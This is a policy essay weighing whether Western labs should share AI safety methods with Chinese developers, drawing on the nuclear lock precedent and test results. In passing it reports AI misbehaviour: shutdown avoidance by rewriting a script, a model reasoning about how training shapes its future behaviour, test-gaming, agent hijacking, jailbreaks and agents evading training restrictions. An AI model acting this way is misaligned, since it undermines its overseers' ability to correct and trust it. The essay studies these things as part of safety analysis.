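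Suppose a serious failure would cost other countries $300 billion, in line with Amodei's guess, and has a 2 percent chance of happening over the next two years. L is then $6 billion. A supporter of sharing might put the chance of adoption at 50 percent, the risk removed at 30 percent and the cost at $200 million. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × $6 billion, or $900 million, so the lab should share. All these numbers are invented for illustration, and a critic could reach the opposite answer by changing only one or two of them.

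| View | a | r | L | a × r × L | c | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 50% | 30% | $6 billion | $900 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Doubts that Chinese developers would use the method or that it would work | 10% | 5% | $6 billion | $30 million | $200 million | No |
| Thinks a disaster is ten times less likely | 50% | 30% | $600 million | $90 million | $200 million | No |
| Fears a military loss | 50% | 30% | $6 billion | $900 million | $2 billion | No |

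The last critic disagrees with the supporter only about c. A 0.1 percent chance that the added capability tips a conflict, at a cost of $2 trillion, is enough to give the critic's figure of $2 billion. Better evidence about safeguards would hardly change this critic's mind, because even if adoption were certain, the method would have to remove more than a third of the risk to be worth sharing. The critic in the second row might change sides if Z.ai adopted a published method and independent tests showed that it worked.

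Hinton claims, in effect, that c is close to zero for methods that keep AI under control. If he is right, even the critic in the second row should share them, since a benefit of $30 million would be enough.

The case for sharing can also depend on whether the danger comes from misuse or accidents. If the whole $6 billion loss came from criminals using downloaded weights, a method might remove 5 percent of the risk, and at a 50 percent chance of adoption the benefit would be $150 million, less than the supporter's own estimate of the cost. If the whole loss came from accidents and the method removed 30 percent of it, the benefit at the same chance of adoption would be $900 million again. Two people who agree on the size of the danger can therefore disagree about sharing because one is more worried about misuse and the other about accidents.

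The formula is easy to misuse. L should exclude harm that would happen anyway, such as an attack that a criminal could carry out just as well with Grok, because including it overstates the benefit of safer Chinese models. L also omits harm to people in China, who would probably suffer first from many accidents. A government concerned only with its own interests might accept that omission, but anyone who values their safety equally should add this harm, which strengthens the case for sharing.

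The other mistake is to multiply c by a, which assumes that a developer who ignores the safety benefit gains nothing else. DeepSeek's use of constitution-style training suggests that a recipient can take the capability and leave the safety, so c may apply in full even when the benefit is zero. That makes the third premise, whether Chinese developers would use the methods for safety, more important than it first appears. Z.ai at least saw a reason for caution with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company first offered the model only to selected security partners, then made the weights public.

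## The nuclear precedent of permissive action links

Supporters of sharing often point out that the United States once gave safety technology to a much more dangerous rival. In the early 1960s, it explained to the Soviet Union how to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. It later declined to do the same for China and Pakistan. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why some of these transfers happened and others didn't in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

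### The lock and its purpose

A PAL blocks a step in arming a weapon until someone enters the right code, so a soldier can have a bomb and still be unable to use it. The United States developed the locks because it worried about the weapons it kept with its own allies. In 1960, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the idea. A group from the committee toured NATO bases late that year. On a German runway they reportedly found an aircraft carrying working nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit and a lone 18-year-old American sentry holding a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

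President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those with American units, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
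3. Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against the first danger and would deter the third. The fourth needed more research on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

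Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get a simple electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. On some bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner put the cost at about $23 million and expected installation to finish in August 1964. In 1974, however, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller battlefield weapons still had no PALs, and it took two more years to finish installing them.

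Locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a missile without orders. That missile could destroy an American city, and the American response could lead to a full nuclear war. A Soviet lock would reduce that danger without increasing the missile's range, accuracy or explosive power. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want one, because their country would suffer the retaliation and they did not want officers to control nuclear weapons without their authority.

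### What reached the Soviet Union

According to Bucknall and colleagues, the Americans were able to share basic designs for the early locks because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. American officials also discussed the idea in public. John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke about the locks at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order.

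Wiesner's memo shows how easy the main idea was to explain: a weapon should stay inoperable until it receives a numerical code held by a higher headquarters. Knowing this would not help an engineer build a better warhead. Soviet engineers would still have had to design locks to suit their own weapons, but they had a large nuclear industry to do it with.

It is much less clear what the Soviets did with the information. Ding reports a belief that the Soviet Union had PALs by the end of the 1960s. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that early Soviet weapons had no such blocking devices and got them only "much later", but doesn't give a date. The two accounts may be compatible, because Podvig describes arrangements that began in the 1950s.

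Moscow also had other ways to keep control. A special directorate of the defence ministry stored the warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft, and its staff would fit them only on orders from above. In the second half of the 1960s, missile crews began taking custody of armed missiles in silos, so separate storage no longer gave the same protection. Soviet designers then worked on a command system that made it physically impossible to launch the missiles in peacetime until the leadership had sent a preliminary command. According to Podvig, one of their design targets was to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers with that target would probably have thought of a coded lock without American help.

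The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a country can share a safety technology with an enemy without doing itself much harm, but much weaker evidence that the sharing made the enemy's weapons safer. In the break-even formula, c was close to zero, but historians can't say how much of the risk the transfer removed.

### The refusals to China and Pakistan

By the time China became a candidate to receive permissive action link technology, the locks had become hard to explain without also explaining a good deal about the weapons around them. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory set out in 1961 to make a weapon that would become unusable if someone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown it could work. Later designers buried the lock deep inside the weapon. On some models, entering too many wrong codes would disable the bomb until it went back to the factory.

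David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in November 2007 that this worry had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing PALs with China in the early 1990s. The Bush administration had the same argument over Pakistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Many government experts wanted to offer the locks because they considered Pakistan's arsenal especially vulnerable to terrorists, but others feared Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The administration gave Pakistan other help with nuclear security, such as helicopters and detection equipment, but not the locks. Pakistani officials had their own suspicions, including that American technology might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads.

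RAND describes another American fear, that firmer control over launches might lead Pakistan's leaders to keep their weapons at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk. Pakistan was widely thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, which slows a launch but is fairly safe. A good lock would make it less frightening to put the two together.

The history of the American locks gives this fear some support. US commanders resisted PALs for years, and accepted them partly because the locks let them disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Dispersal made the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, but it also meant moving live nuclear weapons during the crisis. So a lock can change how its owner deploys a bomb without making the bomb more powerful.

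### Ding's explanation

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares the two fields, Ding argues that whether two sides can share a safety technology depends on how complex it is and how much they trust each other. Even enemies can share a simple technology. Sharing a complex one takes close work between experts rather than a short explanation, and because each side risks exposing something sensitive in the process, they need a high degree of trust.

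This fits the cases fairly well. The Soviet Union got the early lock, which was simple, but China didn't get the later, complex one. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons scientists did cooperate on complex work to protect warheads and nuclear material, but through years of visits and joint projects.

RAND puts more weight on whether the experts already know each other, and credits earlier engagement for the Soviet success as well. But there had been little engagement by 1962. Soviet and Western scientists had met at the Pugwash conferences since 1957 and had discussed in Geneva in 1958 how to detect nuclear tests, but they hadn't worked on each other's weapons. Ding's explanation seems better here, since the lock takes only an hour to explain, and experts can do that without already knowing each other well.

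RAND's point is stronger for China, where it says circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. That cooperation evidently didn't build enough trust to discuss warheads.

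There are too few cases to separate the effects of complexity and trust from those of other differences between the cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state but not Pakistan, so it restricts helping Pakistan with nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration was also dealing with China only a few years after the killings around Tiananmen Square, when a proposal to improve Chinese nuclear weapons in any way would have been hard to defend in Congress.

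Trust between experts can also outlast trust between governments, though it does not replace it. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. From 2014 to 2020, it worked with Chinese nuclear experts, partly on keeping nuclear and radiological material from terrorists. The US and Chinese governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026), a Washington nonprofit. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue.

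RAND advises starting such relationships on AI now, even if the meetings cover only governance and convey no technical secrets, because the two countries may need them later. The nuclear record moderately supports that advice. It suggests that a lack of contact can prevent a transfer, but that decades of contact may not be enough to produce one.

### Comparing the lock with an alignment method

Wiesner assured Kennedy that the lock wouldn't make the weapons less reliable, and nobody suggested that it would make them more powerful. Many alignment methods, most clearly preference fine-tuning, do make a model more powerful.

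Sharing an alignment method also requires transferring more than sharing a lock design does. "Require a code" conveys most of the idea behind an early PAL, but "train the model to admit failure" leaves out the necessary data and tacit know-how. Alignment is harder to test, too. Soviet engineers could find out whether a lock worked by entering a wrong code, whereas a model may report its failures accurately in a thousand tests and then hide one in a situation that nobody tried.

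Ownership further complicates the comparison. The Soviet government owned every Soviet bomb and could order a lock for each, whereas Chinese models belong to dozens of companies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure needed for nuclear fission with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are public. A safety measure that the Chinese government required of its own companies might not bind people who download their models abroad. Unlike an American AI company, the inventors of the PAL also didn't have to worry that the recipient would use it to take their customers.

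A more basic difference is that the lock restrains people, while an alignment technique is often meant to restrain the model. All four dangers on Wiesner's list involve somebody trying to use a weapon. An AI system can itself look for a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did with their training environment in July 2026, and a bomb cannot. Even a perfect lock on who may start an AI system would not control what the system does after an authorised person has started it.

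The AI safeguard most like a PAL is an approval gate, which blocks certain actions until an authorised person permits them. A company could require two employees to enter codes before an AI agent transfers money, changes its own software or copies itself to another server. The gate would add little or nothing to the agent's abilities, and the company could describe it to a rival without revealing how it trains its models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing techniques that reliably stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, if they lower the overall risk and reveal no commercial or security secrets. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding's study is also relevant to whether "Permissive Action Links for AI" are feasible.

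An approval gate has a worse version of the weakness that Wiesner saw in the first PALs. Like a filter, it does not stop someone who has downloaded the model. A thief with a stolen bomb has one weapon and, on later weapons, only a few guesses at the code, while someone with downloaded weights can make unlimited copies and keep trying. Developers also have no dependable way to make a model disable itself when someone tampers with it, as a bomb can.

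Filters on requests and answers also resemble the lock fairly closely. They don't change the main model's abilities, and a developer can explain the principle in a talk. But a filter has to classify requests by meaning, which is harder than comparing two numbers as a lock does, so a good filter depends on training data that its owner may not want to reveal. Refusal training has a similar purpose to the lock but is much easier to remove. Power aversion would add little to a model's abilities, just as a lock adds little to a weapon's, but it can't be tested as simply as a lock can, by entering a wrong code.

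Preference fine-tuning, honesty training and interpretability are much less like the lock. They change or examine the model's internal workings, and the most useful details come from experience, so the early transfer to the Soviet Union is a poor guide for sharing them. A private briefing on honesty training is more like the joint work with Russia in the 1990s, which took years of contact, or the later lock that Washington decided not to explain to China.

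## Whether Chinese developers lack know-how or lack incentives

Sharing a safety method helps only if the recipient doesn't already have it and would use it. If Z.ai's engineers know how to train a model to refuse to write attack code, but the company sees no reason to, a briefing from Anthropic won't help. The third premise of the argument for sharing, that Chinese developers would use Western techniques, therefore depends on why their safety work is weaker now.

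Chinese developers may lack know-how, incentives or resources, and each explanation predicts a different pattern. If they lack know-how, their engineers haven't learned the alignment methods or can't make them work from the published papers. If they lack incentives, they could do the work, but no customer, investor or regulator rewards them for it. If they lack resources, they want to do the work but have too few people and chips.

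| Explanation | What developers would neglect | Who would do best | What would bring improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing know-how | New or unpublished methods, whatever the topic | Companies close to safety researchers | A paper, code or a briefing |
| Weak incentives | Work that nobody demands, even if it is cheap and the method is public | Companies with strict customers or regulators | A new rule, a lost contract or a lawsuit |
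| Scarce staff and compute | Expensive work, such as long test campaigns | The richest companies | More money and chips |

A company can have all three problems at once. A briefing helps only with missing know-how. Ready-made code and data would also save a short-staffed company some work.

### How large the gap is

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and nine of those had a result available by launch. The count probably overstates the problem, because 857 releases is about 95 per company and must include many minor variants. Companies may also have tested models privately.

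Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that researches AI safety and advises companies, found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). A single report was enough for a developer to be counted, so the other five had reported no safety results with any of their releases that year.

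Outside tests show weaknesses in the models themselves. In autumn 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave harmful answers to common jailbreaks 94 percent of the time, versus 8 percent for comparable American systems. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so its tests did not include any filters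 on the company's own service.

Newer Chinese models have a mixed record on safeguards. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but CAISI thought it might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Simple bypasses still worked on its successor, GLM-5.3, at least 64 percent of the time in tests by Fasano and colleagues. A year earlier, common jailbreaks succeeded against American models only 8 percent of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but Chinese safeguards seem to be more than a year behind, while general ability is four to nine months behind. If Chinese safeguards were weak only because Chinese models are less advanced overall, the two lags should be closer.

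Companies' safety practices don't divide neatly by country. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on these practices, Anthropic came first and led five of the six categories. DeepSeek failed, but so did the American company xAI and France's Mistral, which came last. Z.ai and Alibaba placed just behind Meta and ahead of xAI. Western companies are also becoming less open. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40.

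The gap also narrows when the danger comes from the model itself. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models, Chinese and Western, in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs of strategic deception in several. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in his newsletter, Import AI, that Western researchers were finding much the same.

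A more recent example comes from the safety lab Apollo Research. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model occasionally reasons, unprompted, that what it does now might be used to train later models. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Højmark and Newman suggest that the behaviour probably grew out of the model's efforts to work out how to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. The finding is weak evidence of negligence at Z.ai, since the researchers published it partly so that other developers would know to look for the behaviour.

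Good scores may also overstate how well a model behaves, because a model that recognises a test can behave better in it than in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing they were in a test to noticing nearly as often as American models within a few months.

### Signs of missing know-how

Technical research on frontier safety is well established in the United States and newer in China, as Sheehan notes. Chinese research is growing quickly. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the subject in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But most of the research groups are at universities, so academics may understand a technique such as honesty training thoroughly while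 product teams at AI companies don't learn how to do it.

China also has fewer institutions for testing models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American institutes, dates only from February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a network of existing bodies with eminent leaders and limited resources. The state began work on a new safety benchmark only in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns behind it.

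Older benchmarks have not always lasted. Jeffrey Ding checked on three of them in his newsletter ChinAI, and one stood out for its regular updates. It comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, which has run the tests since April 2024 and, according to ChinAI, launched a new round for 2026.

Chinese specialists are nonetheless aware of Western work. A CAICT report on AI safety cites a German centre's working paper on jailbreaks and a widely used international list of language-model vulnerabilities, as ChinAI points out. The Shanghai AI Lab ran its 2025 evaluation with the British institute's Inspect software. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement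 on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents were collected in April 2024, so this awareness goes back at least that far.

DeepSeek provides the best evidence that a leading company already has much of the basic skill. It paid Concordia AI to test the August version of its V4 Pro model but had no say over the tests or the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model much safer than the April version. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, but guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, most on biology. Guardrails also reduced how often the model rewrote a script to avoid being shut down, from 40 percent of the relevant cases to 12 percent.

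A company that can run guardrails this effective doesn't need to be taught the basics. The 12 percent is a different matter, because nobody in the West has a reliable fix for that behaviour either. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes similar problems on long tasks, where the model exploited gaps in monitoring and followed deceptive instructions.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that across the industry, safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. Developers made progress where good methods were already public and little where methods are immature everywhere. We would expect this pattern if developers lacked know-how, but incentives could also explain it, because misuse is more embarrassing for a company.

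### What the Chinese system rewards

A Chinese company must register its model and pass tests before offering it to the public. Sheehan writes that the early rules aimed to stop AI from disrupting the country's existing controls on information. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, requires developers to have a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. Violations of core socialist values come first on the standard's list of risks. A developer that falls short may have to delay its launch, so it has a powerful reason to get those refusals right.

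Political requirements have remained part of China's technical rules for AI as those rules have expanded. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) traces a set of March 2025 standards to the Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator under the party's propaganda department. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study that found standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Enforcement has had similar priorities. A campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026 mainly targeted deepfakes, fraud and disinformation, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Loss of control ranked lower in official thinking, and one state think tank rated it a medium-to-low priority, AI Safety in China reported.

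Competition also weakens the incentive to test for safety. Chinese developers set their prices to undercut American ones, according to *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee call open-weight release a deliberate state strategy, backed by public capital, to make other countries dependent. Whether or not Beijing planned it, a company trying to win users with free weights gains little from a month of safety testing, during which a rival may release something better. The company also doesn't usually pay for the damage when a stranger misuses a downloaded copy.

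Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a company recognising a danger and releasing a model anyway. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released the model with weak refusals, although better refusal training would have cost little and the methods had been public for years. Lack of know-how is a poor explanation for that choice. Z.ai may have judged that better refusals weren't worth the effort because attackers can remove them from open weights, or that they would annoy legitimate security researchers.

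### Refusals about Tiananmen and refusals about weapons

The same training produces refusals to questions about Tiananmen Square and to questions about nerve agents, so a developer that lacked the know-how would have a model that was weak at both. If the model reliably refuses the questions about Tiananmen Square but readily answers the ones about nerve agents, its developer probably knows how to train refusals and has chosen where to use them.

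Published tests suggest that Chinese models follow the party line on politics but have weak security. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeat the official line. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, and nearly every jailbreak worked on R1-0528. *Red Lines* covers seven Chinese developers and finds that each new model is more closely aligned with the party's ideology, while security remains weak.

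The tests don't settle whether Chinese developers lack know-how or incentives, because testers usually ask political questions plainly but wrap dangerous ones in a jailbreak. R1-0528 might drop the party line just as quickly under the same jailbreak, which would mean its political training is no more robust than its safety training. Some of the political slant may also come from pretraining on censored Chinese text, which requires no skill in training refusals. And a list of forbidden political subjects is easier to write than a list of dangerous biology questions, which requires a biologist who can tell a vaccine researcher's question from an attacker's.

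A fair test would run the weights without any outer filter and ask the model matched political and weapons questions, first plainly and then with identical jailbreaks, in both Chinese and English. This would be cheap, since most of the models are free to download. Until someone does it, the pattern supports the incentives explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Whether staff and chips are the obstacle

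Chinese companies have fewer resources than American ones. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry working around a shortage of computing power, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* refers to American companies' "commanding resource lead".

A chip shortage limits some safety methods more than others. Fine-tuning needs little computing, so a shortage is a poor explanation for weak refusals. Filters need more because they run on every request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* paper put the added computing at about 24 percent, which would be a burden for a company already short of chips. Dangerous-capability evaluations need long runs and, for biology, expert staff. Scarcity could therefore explain why few Chinese companies publish thorough tests, but it does less to explain GLM-5.3's refusals.

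The ranking doesn't match the companies' wealth either. Z.ai placed ahead of Alibaba, which is far larger, and xAI failed despite having one of the world's largest computing clusters. The index covers few companies and rewards published documents, so it can't rule out scarce resources as a cause of low scores, but wealth is plainly not enough for a good score.

### New commitments and rules

Chinese safety practice has changed enough since 2025 that any fixed judgement of it is risky. Z.ai had already joined the safety pledges AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, which the lab used in its July 2025 evaluation. The framework sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

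DeepSeek followed on December 3, 2026, with a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company sorts unreleased models into three tiers. L1 models are less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model, L2 models match or beat it, and L3 models reach the level of the best closed models. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek will test, without the guardrails of its own service, every model it plans to release openly. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the open release of any model above L1.

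This is a serious policy on paper, and the rule about testing without guardrails addresses the main weakness of open weights. But the tiers are flawed because they measure a model against its rivals. Each time another company releases a more dangerous open model, the L1 ceiling rises and DeepSeek may release more without its committee's approval. Concordia AI found V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight model in every area it tested, which would presumably put it in L1. Liu also notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

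Government documents have moved beyond content security too. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warns that AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and that open models help misuse spread. It isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In May 2026, a working group on AI safety standards met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards, with more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Version 3.0 of the framework came out that September.

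Binding law has moved more slowly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the cyberspace regulator has not rushed to issue new hard rules since those on generative AI. The revised Cybersecurity Law put no binding duties on AI developers, according to AI Safety in China. Beijing can act firmly when it wants to. Its rules on companion chatbots ban virtual partners for minors, while a standards body's 90-page study of AI agents, published around the same time, is only research, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

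### What would change the incentives

Regulation is the most direct way to change developers' incentives, because China already has a bank of questions that models must refuse. If the Cyberspace Administration added several hundred questions about pathogens and cyberattacks, companies would have the same reason to train models to refuse them as they have for political questions. The rule would need to cover the raw weights as well as the hosted service, because otherwise companies could comply by adding a filter to the service.

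Access to foreign markets may already be giving Chinese developers a reason to work on safety. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable models, and the four risks in DeepSeek's policy are nearly the same four that the EU's code of practice tells developers to assess. DeepSeek also chose an evaluator that the European AI Office had invited to a workshop on the qualifications of outside testers. The company hasn't said that it was responding to Europe, but the resemblance probably isn't a coincidence. American policy could weaken this incentive. If the US government bars all Chinese models from federal work regardless of safety, Chinese developers can't win that business by improving their safeguards.

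Liability is a weaker incentive so far. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative software in an opinion this autumn, so harm alone doesn't make the provider liable. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy increases the care expected of developers and providers. Publishing a cheap and effective method would therefore help indirectly, because a company that ignored it would probably have more trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care. A customer of a Korean bank would still struggle to bring such a case in a Chinese court.

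An accident could change incentives quickly. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China first hailed the work and then punished him. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of embryos, required central approval for research on human gene editing and set up a national ethics committee. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* uses the case to argue that outside pressure can bring Chinese rules into line with international ones, "at least on paper". But the rules changed only after a scandal, which involved one scientist whom the state could easily punish. Beijing would have less to gain from blaming the developer if a model failed after thousands of foreign companies had downloaded it.

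### What this means for the third premise

The evidence suggests that the obstacle varies by method. For ordinary refusals and filters, Chinese developers mostly have the knowledge, and incentives explain more of the gap. For keeping long-running agents honest and under control, everyone lacks know-how, and Western labs are only partly ahead, which limits what they could share. For dangerous-capability evaluations, all three explanations probably apply.

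The value *a* in the break-even formula should therefore be the extra chance of adoption that sharing creates, rather than the company's general willingness to adopt safety methods. To use invented figures again, suppose DeepSeek has a 60 percent chance of building a good biology filter by itself and a 70 percent chance with help. Sharing then adds only 10 points. With the supporter's other figures unchanged, the benefit falls from $900 million to $180 million, slightly less than the assumed cost of $200 million. If help with honest reporting raised the chance of adoption from 20 to 70 percent, the benefit would be $900 million again.

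The methods that Chinese companies would adopt most eagerly tend to be the ones that improve their products and therefore transfer the most capability. A developer needs a reason other than product improvement to adopt a method that only makes a model refuse dangerous biology questions.

Where a method comes from may also affect whether Chinese developers adopt it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports but says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Free software like Inspect avoids that objection because the Shanghai AI Lab could use it without accepting anyone's supervision.

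The next few model releases could show which explanation is right. If a Western lab published the code and data for a refusal method that needs little money or compute, and the next GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models resisted jailbreaks much better with no change in the rules, the main obstacle would have been a lack of know-how. If refusals didn't improve until Beijing added weapons questions to its registration tests, and then improved within a single release, the companies would already have known how to do it. Improvement only at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would suggest that the other companies lacked money and chips.

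## The national-security objections and the replies

Sharing a method could be a mistake if it damaged American and allied security enough, even if the Chinese developer needed the method, wanted it and used it well. That damage is *c* in the break-even formula. Critics give seven reasons for thinking *c* is large, and the replies are much stronger for some methods than for others.

### Military and surveillance use

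Guest and Williams use "proliferation" to mean the spread of knowledge about building AI with greater offensive or dual-use abilities. Dual-use abilities, such as writing complex software, serve both civilian and military purposes. The fear is that work meant to make a chatbot safer will give a rival's army or police a better tool. Guest and Williams say proliferation could also cause accidents. A smaller gap between competitors may tempt them to cut corners, and a larger number of capable developers makes it more likely that one is careless.

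Civilian AI can easily reach the Chinese military. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said that China's doctrine of military-civil fusion explicitly directs commercial AI into military and intelligence work. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the People's Liberation Army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The paper also describes how security agencies in Xinjiang use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

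Supporters of sharing can reply that the army bought those models without a Western briefing, so the purchases don't show what a briefing would add. A filter for questions about nerve agents wouldn't help an army run a drone swarm, but a method for making models report honestly might help quite a lot, because a commander needs to know when the software has lost track of a drone.

Chhabra also told the senators that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If that is right, shared know-how matters less. But Anthropic describes better algorithms as a multiplier of computing power, and RAND warns that more efficient model designs are especially useful to developers under chip controls. A lab should therefore check both whether a method improves the model and whether it saves computing power. Direct preference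 optimisation would have failed the second check in 2023, because it saves computing power by removing the separate reward model from training.

### What a safeguard gives away

A lab can also reveal information about its country's offensive or dual-use AI against the government's wishes, even if it passes on no know-how. Guest and Williams call this "unintended capabilities disclosure".

Guest and Williams describe how others can infer a lab's capabilities from its red teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour. For example, if an engineer from an American lab mentions at a workshop that the company has just started testing whether its models can design new toxins, Chinese participants may conclude that its unreleased model is good enough at chemistry to make the test worthwhile, even if the engineer says nothing about the results. Guest and Williams add that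 a sudden tightening of safeguards could send the same signal, and that some advice on running tests is relevant only to models above a certain level.

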